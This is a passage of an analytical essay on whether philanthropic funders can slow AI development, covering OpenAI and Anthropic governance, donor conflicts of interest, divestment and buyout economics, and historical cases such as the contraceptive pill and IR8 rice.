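In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority over the company, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined it, also in 2021. If donors could ever influence OpenAI's behaviour through its board, these were favourable conditions.

The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner, lost their seats. Some of the former directors testified about the decision in 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

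The board had not said that it wanted to slow AI down, so this was not a direct test of whether a board can. But it would probably have faced the same difficulty if it had tried to. Employees owned shares in the company, and many were about to sell some at a valuation of around $86 billion. They could also take their knowledge to Microsoft, which had the chips to continue the work. A board that wants to slow a company needs its staff to accept the decision, and they are likely to lose money if they do.

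### Musk's attempts to control OpenAI

Musk tried to gain control of OpenAI while he was still a donor. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and he left the board that year.

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had "stolen a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he asked the court to make the company pay more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring. "I gave them free funding to create a startup," he told the court. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had never committed to remain a non-profit in return for his gifts, and that Musk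 himself had pushed for a for-profit company.

On 18 May 2026 a jury took about 90 minutes to find that Elon Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk said he would appeal. The case suggests that a donor who wants a laboratory to remain a charity should put that condition in writing and be ready to enforce it within a few years. That condition might not slow the laboratory down, because a charity can also build AI quickly.

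Musk also tried to buy the control that his donations had not given him. In 2025 he led a group of investors that offered to buy the non-profit's assets, but its board refused. When the directors of an ordinary company reject a bid, the bidder can still try to buy shares directly from shareholders. Musk's group did not have that option because a non-profit has no shareholders.

By then he had founded a competitor, xAI. He had helped start OpenAI because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and xAI added another developer to the race.

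### Who controls the two companies now

In September 2025, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, promised that the company's non-profit would keep control and own a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). OpenAI reorganised the next month, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company.

The foundation controls OpenAI through a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors, not through its 26% stake, which the other shareholders could easily outvote. A committee of the foundation's board can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model the committee considers unsafe. These rights give a charity more formal power over the pace of advanced AI than any outside donor has ever had. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. A long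 delay would also reduce the value of the foundation's main asset.

From the beginning, Anthropic's founders tried to keep control away from investors. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the main addition to this structure, a trust that holds a special class of shares so that people with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose some of its directors.

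Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and the trust elects four of the seven directors. A foundation that bought every share on the market would therefore still lose a vote against the founders.

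So outside funders can advise Anthropic but not overrule it. Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 to help it keep its ethical commitments. With so few votes, Omidyar Network has to rely on persuasion. It took no such stake in OpenAI but may have had more influence there, by helping to petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit. An attorney general can take a charity to court, and OpenAI negotiated its new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

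The founders and trustees have the votes to slow Anthropic down, but the company has made that expensive by committing to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Roughly $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could afford a short pause. A pause of several years would leave it paying for data centres it could not fully use, unless its suppliers agreed to change the contracts.

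### Donors whose wealth is AI shares

Anthropic's listing could produce more philanthropic money than AI safety has ever had. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 60 times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly raised the pledge's value to around $150 billion, and that increase alone was about 20 times the funders' expected giving.

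Shortly before the listing, Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund and said it intends to give the fund 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $55–75 billion at the offer price, depending on how one counts the company's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. Business Today reports that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together devote about 20% of the company to the public good.

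Little of this money will arrive soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year. The donors have not promised the money to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told WFTV that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

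The larger problem is that these donors would lose money if AI slowed down. Suppose a donor who owns $10 billion of AI shares considers spending $50 million on a campaign for strict limits on training. If the campaign succeeded and the shares fell by 5%, the donor would lose $500 million, ten times the cost of the campaign. An honest donor may accept that loss. Tallinn pays for efforts to restrict AI although he is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and he has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that inspect one another's security. But a field that depends on such donors needs many of them to act against their own financial interests.

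Because of the same dependence, safety groups may lose much of their funding if AI companies do badly, perhaps just when a weaker industry would be easier to regulate. The Next Web notes that gifts from founders, employees and company budgets all come from the same few companies. Some donors see this as an advantage and call it mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, their shares rise in value and they can spend more on safety when the danger is greatest. This works as a way to fund research but works badly as a way to slow AI, because the donors become rich only if AI companies keep growing.

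Anthropic also says that nobody may use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions in any country. This prevents the company from using a charitable fund to buy favourable laws, but it also rules out using the fund to campaign for laws that would slow AI. Anthropic still gives to politics directly. It supports Public First Action, an advocacy group, and calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips. Such controls would hold back Chinese developers much more than Anthropic.

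Other funders try to remove the conflict of interest by giving up their shares. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. Any large return will go to philanthropy, so the couple cannot profit personally, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still give them more to donate.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule, under which it will give such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation as soon as it receives them, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments, worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total, before the end of 2027. The rule covers future investments, not the fortune that pays for most of its grants. The Astralis Foundation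 goes further in one respect, by refusing donations from major AI companies and their employees.

Coefficient Giving also bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, and encourages those considering a board seat to attend as observers instead. This is a change from 2017, when a board seat was a large part of what Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI. Observers have fewer conflicts of interest than board members, but they cannot vote.

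### Foundations and unaccountable power

The political theorist Rob Reich would question a funder's right to slow AI down even if the funder had no financial interest in it. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that a large foundation turns private wealth into power over public life without the usual accountability. Unlike a business or a politician, a foundation has no customers or voters to lose when it does its job badly. The organisations best placed to see its mistakes depend on it for grants, so they have reason to keep quiet. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost, because donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

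Reich would keep foundations, which he thinks can justify their privileges by funding long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid and letting the public decide whether to adopt the results. Research into whether AI models deceive their users fits this defence well, because governments and developers can use or ignore the findings, but paying to close a laboratory gives the public no such choice.

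Tuna sees the same freedom as philanthropy's great strength. "Governments need to justify decisions to voters; businesses answer to shareholders," she told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. Foundations face fewer such constraints, so they can take risks. She gives the example of diseases that persist because companies see little profit in treating the poor. Her argument is a good one for mosquito nets, which a family can refuse, but it is weaker for the pace of AI, because nobody can opt out of a delay. People with an untreatable illness might have to wait longer for a cure, whatever they thought of AI's risks.

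If private funders could set AI's pace, it would also depend on the opinions of very few people. They disagree with one another, and the richer ones' views would prevail. Tallinn wants off-switches and speed limits. Tuna wants to manage AI's risks, but she regrets that early accidents led Americans to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, one of the longest technological delays on record. She thinks better rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

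Some funders have made themselves a little more accountable, but only as far as they choose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants, and in 2026 it invited nine organisations to comment on controversial ones. It has named only four of them, and the panel cannot block a grant. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of its grants, but Manifund found that the database omitted its large grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving had announced that grant, but an outsider who relied on the database would have badly underestimated what the largest funder spends on AI.

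### AI companies are private powers too

Defenders of the funders reply that private individuals already decide how fast AI develops. Voters did not choose Altman or the seven people who can outvote every other shareholder in Anthropic. If funders stopped trying to influence the pace of AI, the decision would stay with the companies unless a government took it over. The companies also have much more money, so the funders can at most slightly offset their influence.

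This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the funders. But it does not show that the funders have a right to decide, because they are still unaccountable even if the companies are too. The companies also answer to more people than foundations do. They can lose customers, investors and staff, a risk OpenAI's board faced in 2023. But most of these people want AI to advance quickly. Customers want better models, and employees want their shares to rise. People who might die in an AI accident or lose their jobs to AI have no vote in the company unless they own shares.

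The strength of the objection depends on what the funder does. If a donor buys a laboratory and closes it, the people who wanted its products can't reverse the decision. But when a legislature limits training after a donor-funded campaign, voters can later elect representatives who repeal the limit. Money can distort that process too, especially if legislators mostly hear from groups funded by rich people. The AI industry also funds such groups, including Leading the Future. Most of the restrictions Tallinn supports need a government to adopt them, so the objection is weaker against his campaigning than it would be against a private buyout.

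## Does other money replace what a funder withdraws or buys out?

Buying a laboratory to close it is hard to justify and may achieve nothing, because when a funder takes money, people or equipment away from AI developers, other investors and companies can supply more. Replacement is the share of the loss that they make up. Mechanize's founders expect it to be nearly complete in the long run, because AI is so valuable. A private funder who hopes to slow AI has to take away something that others can't easily replace.

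### A simple model of replacement

If a funder removes a share s of the inputs to AI development and others replace a share r of what the funder removed, total inputs fall by s(1 − r).

The effect on progress depends on its elasticity, b, which measures how strongly progress responds to inputs. If b is 1, halving the inputs halves the speed of progress. If b is 0.5, inputs have to fall to a quarter before the speed halves, because the last chips and researchers add less than the first. The share of progress lost is:

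1 − (1 − s(1 − r))^b

If a funder removes 5% of inputs, others replace 80% of that, and b is 0.5, then inputs fall by 1% and progress falls by about 0.5%, or roughly two days a year. If nobody replaces anything, progress falls by about 2.5%, or nine days a year.

| Removed (s) | Replaced (r) | Elasticity (b) | Progress lost | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 9 |
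| 5% | 95% | 0.5 | 0.1% | ½ |
| 5% | 80% | 1 | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.5 | 1% | 4 |

These inputs are illustrative, and estimates of r and b for AI are largely guesswork. But the table shows why replacement matters most. Doubling s or b doubles the loss, while ending replacement multiplies it by five, and complete replacement reduces it to zero whatever s and b are. Replacement also varies a great deal between the things a funder could remove. One investor's money can substitute for another's, but some of the machines that make chips come from a single company.

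The 5% in the example is far more than philanthropists can afford. It would be about $36 billion a year of the four big companies' capital expenditure, roughly twenty times what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. If those funders spent all $1.85 billion on removing inputs, and each dollar removed a dollar's worth, they would remove about 0.25%. Developers would lose roughly two hours of progress a year if 80% of that were replaced, and eleven hours if none were. To have a larger effect, a funder would need to remove an input that is both hard to replace and cheap relative to its importance.

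The formula also leaves out how long replacement takes. If others replace the whole 5% but need six months to do it, developers lose four or five days in total.

### Selling shares

Divestment means selling shares in companies whose business the owner objects to. When one investor sells Alphabet shares to another, Alphabet neither gains nor loses cash. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe two ways the sale could still affect a company. The new owners might press it to behave better, but that is unlikely, since the people who sold were the ones who cared. Or the sale might raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors. If enough people sell, the share price has to fall before others will buy, and a lower price makes it harder for the company to pay for new projects.

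Their formula for the change in the cost of capital uses three quantities: the fraction of money held by socially conscious investors (e), the fraction of firms those investors avoid (d), and the correlation between the returns of the avoided firms and those of all other firms (ρ). In a simplified textbook calculation that assumes both groups of shares are equally volatile, the extra return on the avoided firms is roughly the market's usual reward for risk multiplied by e/(1 − e), by d and by (1 − ρ). With a 5% reward for risk, an e of 2%, a d of 25% and a ρ of 0.9, the extra return is about 0.0026%.

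The discount needed to attract other buyers depends largely on the correlation between the shares. If two groups of shares rise and fall together, ordinary investors hardly care which they own, so they will buy what others have sold at a tiny discount.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investing makes up less than 2% of American stock market wealth and targets about a quarter of all firms. By their estimate, divestment on this scale changes the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They argue that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

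Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees from its share offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). A penalty of 0.44 basis points on that sum would be $4.6 million a year. Anthropic received that much from customers roughly every 36 minutes in the third quarter.

Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices barely changed when companies joined or left the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund. This evidence concerns small shifts in demand, so it can't show what a mass exit would do, but AI safety funders could cause only small shifts. Nvidia alone is worth about $3.6 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*, so Good Ventures' entire $10 billion would buy less than 0.3% of it.

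Refusing to buy new shares is different, because that money would have gone to the company. But other investors are willing to fund a project they expect to be profitable. Anthropic's offering drew orders for about six times the shares available, according to people familiar with the sale cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*. If four-fifths of those orders had disappeared, Anthropic would still have sold every share. Some of the demand was probably inflated, because investors tend to ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Still, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price.

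The best argument for divestment is that other people can learn from it. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) presents a model in which fossil-fuel shares can collapse if investors come to expect strict climate policy. It also suggests that real divestment might work indirectly, by prompting governments to act or consumers to change their habits. A well-known investor who sold AI shares and explained why might similarly persuade others that strict rules were coming. But the model assumes that a collapse in share prices leads directly to less fuel being burned, and it leaves out fuel reserves that governments or private owners hold. The argument has similar gaps when applied to AI, because a fall in American share prices would not constrain a state-backed developer.

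### Keeping the shares and voting them

Berk and van Binsbergen think that instead of divesting, a socially conscious investor would do better to buy shares in the companies they object to and use the votes. This takes less capital, because a majority of the votes is enough to change a company's leadership.

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reach a similar conclusion in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They show that if most investors care at least somewhat about the harm companies do, voting leads to the best result for society and selling does not. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $100 million and prevent $150 million of harm to other people. A shareholder with a millionth of the shares loses only $100 if it passes, so even mild concern for others is enough reason to vote for it. If most investors are selfish, such votes fail and selling may work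 better, though neither is likely to achieve much.

Frontier developers have largely closed off the option of buying control. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else, and the seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of its shares in the private sale received a class that generally carries no vote. Google and Nvidia each paid $10 billion on those terms, and a foundation would be unlikely to get better ones.

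Berk and van Binsbergen's other recommendation is more useful to philanthropists. They think money has the greatest effect when it pays for worthwhile work that no profit-seeking investor would fund, because that work would not otherwise happen. This favours grants for safety research with no commercial use.

### Buying coal and leaving it in the ground

A buy-out can avoid replacement if the buyer chooses the right thing to buy. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) shows how this might work for fossil fuels. Suppose a group of countries wants to cut the world's coal use and the rest do not. If the group burns less, the price of coal falls and the others burn more. If the group mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. Climate economists call this form of replacement leakage. Harstad reports that most estimates put it between 5% and 25%, though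 one long-run study found up to 130%, which would mean the policy increased emissions.

Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign coal deposits and leave them unused, starting with those most expensive to mine. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne. A seam that costs $20 a tonne to mine earns its owner $40 a tonne, but a seam that costs $57 earns only $3, so its owner should sell it for little more than that. Leaving a tonne of coal in the ground does the climate the same good whichever seam it is in. The group also buys seams that are slightly too expensive to mine today, because their owners would otherwise mine them if the price of coal rose.

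After these purchases, the other countries have no deposits left that a small rise in the coal price would make worth mining. The group can then mine less of its own coal without other countries mining more. In Harstad's model this achieves the best possible outcome, and the unwilling countries don't have to sign a treaty.

*The Stockpile Solution*, a blog post, proposes a cruder approach: a government buys the coal itself and never burns it. This costs the full $60 a tonne instead of $3. The coal industry would welcome the extra demand, and the higher price would encourage other mines to expand.

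Private funders have made purchases of this kind. In 1987 Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, in exchange for protection of nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland. Harstad cites this deal as an example of the same logic, but he also reports the view that unclear property rights are a serious obstacle to paying for forest protection. Coal deposits are easier to protect this way, since a government usually owns them and anyone can check whether a mine is open.

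### What could a funder buy and leave unused in AI?

Chips are the obvious thing for a funder to buy, but manufacturers can make more of them. In that respect chips are more like mined coal than coal deposits, which nobody can add to. Suppose that a 1% rise in price leads factories to make 0.2% more chips and other buyers to want 0.8% fewer. If a funder buys 1% of all chips, the price rises by about 1%, and extra production replaces a fifth of what the funder bought. After a few years, once manufacturers have had time to build factories, a 1% price rise might instead lead them to make 2% more chips. Extra production would then replace about 70% of the funder's purchase.

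Chips also age. Alphabet's servers last around six years, so a funder would have to keep buying new chips to hold back the same share of the world's computing power, while coal left in the ground needs no further payment. The funder's purchases would also help pay for the next generation of chips.

A struggling AI company is closer to Harstad's expensive coal seam, because it earns little and its owners might sell it cheaply. But AI companies are not interchangeable as tonnes of coal are. A handful of developers are responsible for most progress at the frontier, so closing a company far behind them would hardly slow anything. Its staff could also join a competitor the next day, and entrepreneurs might start AI companies hoping that a worried philanthropist would buy them.

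A funder could buy land with a large electricity connection, which is scarce in any given year, and build nothing on it. But the supply grows as utilities add lines, and a developer can build in another country or generate its own power.

Perhaps the closest match is a finished model that a company is about to publish for anyone to download. The company may expect little direct income from publishing it, so a modest payment might persuade the company to keep the model private. Publication is almost impossible to reverse, so preventing it is unusually valuable. But the benefit lasts only until someone else publishes an equally capable model, and the funder would have to trust the company to keep its own model secure. A company could also demand payment for withholding a model it never intended to release.

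None of these inputs has all three features that make coal deposits suitable for buying out: a fixed supply, clear ownership, and a low price for the units that earn the least. This weakens the case for buying AI inputs, but a funder can still use Harstad's reasoning to test any particular purchase by asking how much the owner would earn from using the asset and who could make another.

### Paying researchers to leave

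Leading researchers seem harder to replace than money. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The $1.85 billion that safety funders expected to give in 2026 would pay for 18 departures at that price, or one at the $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered one researcher.

Some researchers would accept less because they already worry about what they are building, but company shares have made money matter less to some of them. Mint reports an estimate that 598 Anthropic employees could each hold shares worth at least $100 million, which comes to at least $59.8 billion in total. A funder would not have to match all of this, because employees who leave keep the shares they have fully earned. Someone with $100 million can afford to quit without a payment, so a payment is unlikely to persuade them. A funder might do better to offer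 interesting work elsewhere or a convincing argument.

Their employer would then look for replacements. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% from a year earlier. That is a net gain of about 3,300 people, or more than 60 a week. At that rate, if a funder persuaded 50 employees to leave, Anthropic could restore its headcount in less than a week.

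Headcount is a poor measure of talent because only a few people know from experience which experiments are worth running. A company that lost 18 of them might take months to recover. If all 18 came from one company, the field as a whole would lose much less, because their former colleagues at competing companies would continue their work.

Anthropic also reports that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, so AI can do some of the work of an engineer who leaves. That does not mean it can replace 90% of the staff, because somebody still has to decide what to build and judge whether it works. If AI takes over the routine work, those decisions may become what limits research, and losing the people who make them would slow it more than before.

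Paying people to quit AI research would probably remove mostly those who worry about safety. A standing offer of millions of dollars to anyone who quits would also give others a strong reason to enter the field.

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind partly avoids the replacement problem because it pays people to do safety work rather than to stop working. If a company replaces everyone who leaves for a new safety organisation, the funder has not slowed the company down, but the safety field has still gained some experienced researchers.

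### Buying a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make and nobody can replace quickly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia designs the ones that AI developers use most. If ASML stopped selling and servicing its machines, r would stay close to zero for years, because they are very hard to copy.

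Nvidia, TSMC and ASML cost far more than any philanthropist can pay. A bare majority of Nvidia's shares would cost about $1.8 trillion at the market price, and a real bid would push the price up. If all seven of Anthropic's founders sold their stakes, worth about $20 billion each at the offer price, they could buy about 4% of Nvidia. At the end of 2025, TSMC was worth more than $1 trillion and ASML roughly $400 billion, which is about 40 times what Good Ventures has.

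A funder who managed to buy ASML and then closed it would also destroy most of the value they had paid for. If they bought only a majority stake, the other shareholders would sue, and could argue that the company was turning away profitable orders to serve its largest owner's cause.

Merger law might not stop a foundation that owned no other chip company from making the purchase, because competition authorities mainly ask whether a deal would reduce competition. They would be much less likely to let one buyer take over two competing suppliers and cut the output of both.

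Security law is a greater obstacle. The American president can block a foreign purchase of an American company on security grounds, and the Netherlands and Taiwan screen purchases of sensitive technology companies too. Governments can also intervene after a sale. In 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it reverse major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars and household appliances, because it feared that Europe would lose essential supplies and know-how. It suspended the order some weeks later. Since the government was willing to intervene over simple chips, it would surely intervene if a new owner tried to close ASML, the country's most important technology company.

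The suppliers also increasingly have reason to want AI to expand. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, so they now gain from its growth both as shareholders and as makers of the chips it needs.

Private funders are least able to control the inputs that are hardest to replace. Governments can restrict these inputs without buying them, so funders would do better to campaign for restrictions than to try to buy the companies that supply them.

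### When customers pay for growth

AI companies that earn revenue depend less on funders who might withhold money. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, a person familiar with the figures told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's reached $17 billion, up 47%. Together the two companies took in as much every six or seven days as safety funders expected to give in the whole year.

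Their finances otherwise differ widely. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations that quarter. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $567 million. She adds that Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, excluding share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. The table also uses figures from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

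| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Funds at the end of September | More than $130 billion | $147 billion, including a credit line |
| Spending commitments | About $750 billion | About $901 billion |

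Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it can fall as quickly as it rises. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, so comparisons between them are approximate.

Divestment would affect Anthropic even less than Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate suggests, because revenue from customers already covers nearly all of its operating costs. Anthropic still needs investors to grow, because it expects to incur about $452 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, and its October rate of revenue would bring in only about $340 billion by then. But it would look to the whole stock market to fund that gap, and no philanthropist is large enough to widen it noticeably.

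Revenue also raises the price of a buy-out. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to early third-quarter figures in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. That is an average, and the last dollar spent probably earns less. Still, a funder who wants to keep computing capacity idle has to outbid a company that makes money by using it. Anthropic already pays far more for short-term capacity than for capacity under long contracts, which suggests that spare chips are scarce. Removing some would therefore hurt developers for a while, but the funder would have to pay high prices.

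Researchers become more expensive for the same reason. Anthropic's revenue per employee passed $6.6 million over the year to September, so it can afford to match almost any offer a charity makes to an important employee. Rising revenue also supports chip suppliers' share prices, which makes those chokepoints even more expensive to buy.

A developer that depends on customers has a different weakness, because customers can leave. About 250 of them each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the year, and a campaign might persuade a few to stop. But a bank that gives up Claude is likely to buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google. The boycott would then shift income from one developer to another, with little effect on the industry's total.

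OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. At its third-quarter rate of loss, its $130 billion would last about three years, and its computing commitments could use up the money sooner. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely grew in October and November, that it shrank its latest funding round, and that investors have become more worried about its finances. If investors lost confidence altogether, OpenAI would have to slow down, whatever philanthropists did.

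A crash like that would also suit Harstad's method better than the present boom does, because failing companies and half-empty data centres would be cheap and few other buyers would want them. But donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have much less to spend.

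## What philanthropy did to the pace of earlier technologies

Nobody has good data on how fully others would replace the resources a funder took away from AI. But philanthropists have tried to speed up or hold back several older technologies, and some of the results are now clear. Six of these attempts concerned the contraceptive pill, rice, coal, mirror-image bacteria, a way of cooling the planet, and nuclear weapons. Judging any of them requires knowing how much the funders spent, what the money bought, and who else was pushing the same way, as well as estimating what would have happened without the funders.

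### The contraceptive pill

Katharine Dexter McCormick inherited more than $35 million when her husband died in 1947, although taxes took much of it, according to HistoryNet. She had long supported birth control. Ms. Magazine's *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* (2025) describes how she supplied the campaigner Margaret Sanger's clinics by smuggling hundreds of diaphragms into the United States in the linings of her coats.

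In 1953 McCormick and Sanger visited Gregory Pincus, a biologist at a small private laboratory in Massachusetts. The laboratory was so poor that Pincus doubled as its janitor, according to PBS. McCormick wrote him a cheque at that meeting. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, gives the amount as $40,000, while HistoryNet gives it as $20,000. She then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year. Her gifts totalled slightly more than $2 million, or about $20 million in today's money.

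Within months Pincus and his colleague Min-Chueh Chang showed that repeated injections of progesterone, a hormone that prevents ovulation during pregnancy, also prevented ovulation in animals. Sanger and others advised McCormick to spread her money across many laboratories and pay for basic research, but she refused because she wanted a product. Trials in women followed, and Ms. Magazine calls some of them "profoundly inhumane and exploitative." American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, seven years after the first cheque.

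Sanger's organisation was already paying for a small study of progesterone in rabbits at the same laboratory, so Philanthropy Roundtable gives McCormick too much credit when it calls her the only funder of this work. Pincus and Chang had begun their hormone research in 1951, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Gregory Goodwin Pincus (1903-1967)*. Scientific American reports that in the same year Carl Djerassi, a chemist at the drug company Syntex, made a similar hormone that worked when swallowed. So chemists had made a suitable ingredient two years before McCormick wrote her first cheque.

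However, few companies wanted to turn Djerassi's hormone into a contraceptive. Several American states restricted birth control, and drug companies feared boycotts. Parke-Davis, which had the American rights to the hormone, declined to sell it for that purpose. Without McCormick, other investors would therefore have been slow to step in. But Syntex found another partner, and a competing pill reached the market in 1962, so somebody would probably have developed one within the following decade. McCormick seems to have brought the pill forward by several years.

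### The first high-yielding tropical rice

In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, with the help of the Philippine government. *An Adventure in Applied Science*, by the institute's first director (Chandler 1992), reports that Ford paid $7.51 million for buildings and equipment and that Rockefeller paid the whole basic operating budget until 1964. By the end of 1966 the institute had cost about $15.7 million, all but about $200,000 of it from the two foundations. The total is roughly $160 million at today's prices, the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

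Traditional tropical rice grew tall and fell over when farmers gave it fertiliser. The institute's breeder, Peter Jennings, propped up tall plants with bamboo sticks and found that they yielded almost as much as plants that stood by themselves. The rice therefore needed a shorter, stronger stem. In 1962 his team made 38 crosses. The eighth combined Peta, a vigorous tall variety from Indonesia, with a short one from Taiwan. A quarter of the about 10,000 plants the team grew in the second generation were short, because a single recessive gene controls the trait. They kept the short plants that ripened early, discarded those that caught a fungal disease, and eventually chose one plant, whose descendants became IR8.

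In 1963 Chandler complained that rice researchers kept reporting yields of 1.5 to 3 tonnes per hectare without explaining why they were so low. IR8 averaged 6.1 tonnes in the institute's 1965 trials. In 1966 it produced 8.2 tonnes there in the dry season and 5.4 in the wet season, and it reached 10.2 at one research station in Pakistan. The institute named the variety on 14 November 1966 and announced it two weeks later. A second variety, IR5, followed in late 1967, after yielding up to 7.1 tonnes in trials.

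IR8 also did well on farms, where new crops often yield less than at research stations. In one Philippine province in 1967, 200 farmers who planted IR8 harvested an average of 5.9 tonnes per hectare, while 127 who grew a tall variety harvested 3.2. The IR8 growers' profit was about 75% higher, although better farmers may have been quicker to try the new seed. Millers paid less for IR8 because its grains were chalky and broke easily, faults that the institute bred out of later varieties.

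Others did part of the work. Breeders in Taiwan had produced a successful short rice in the mid-1950s, and President Ferdinand Marcos helped spread IR8 through the Philippines. Asian governments also increasingly needed such seed because several countries were running out of new land to farm.

The best evidence of what would have happened without the foundations comes from Chandler's attempts to find other donors. In April 1964 he spent a day at the headquarters of USAID, the American aid agency, asking for help with the institute's basic budget, and every official turned him down. In 1968 Canada's prime minister approved a grant, but politicians from wheat-growing provinces blocked it because they feared that more rice would reduce Canadian wheat sales to Asia. By 1970 USAID had become the institute's third major donor, and Canada followed in 1972. Governments were willing to pay only after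 the institute had proven results, so the foundations' early money was much harder to replace than their later money.

A 1982 review for the institute's donors estimated that spending of about $20 million a year produced extra rice worth $1.5 billion a year. If benefits rise to a certain level and stay there, getting them a year earlier adds roughly one year of benefits at that level. In 1960s prices, $1.5 billion is about $500 million, or around 30 times what the institute had cost by 1966. Even if the review overstated the benefit tenfold, getting it a year earlier would have repaid the institute's cost up to 1966 about three times over.

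### Beyond Coal

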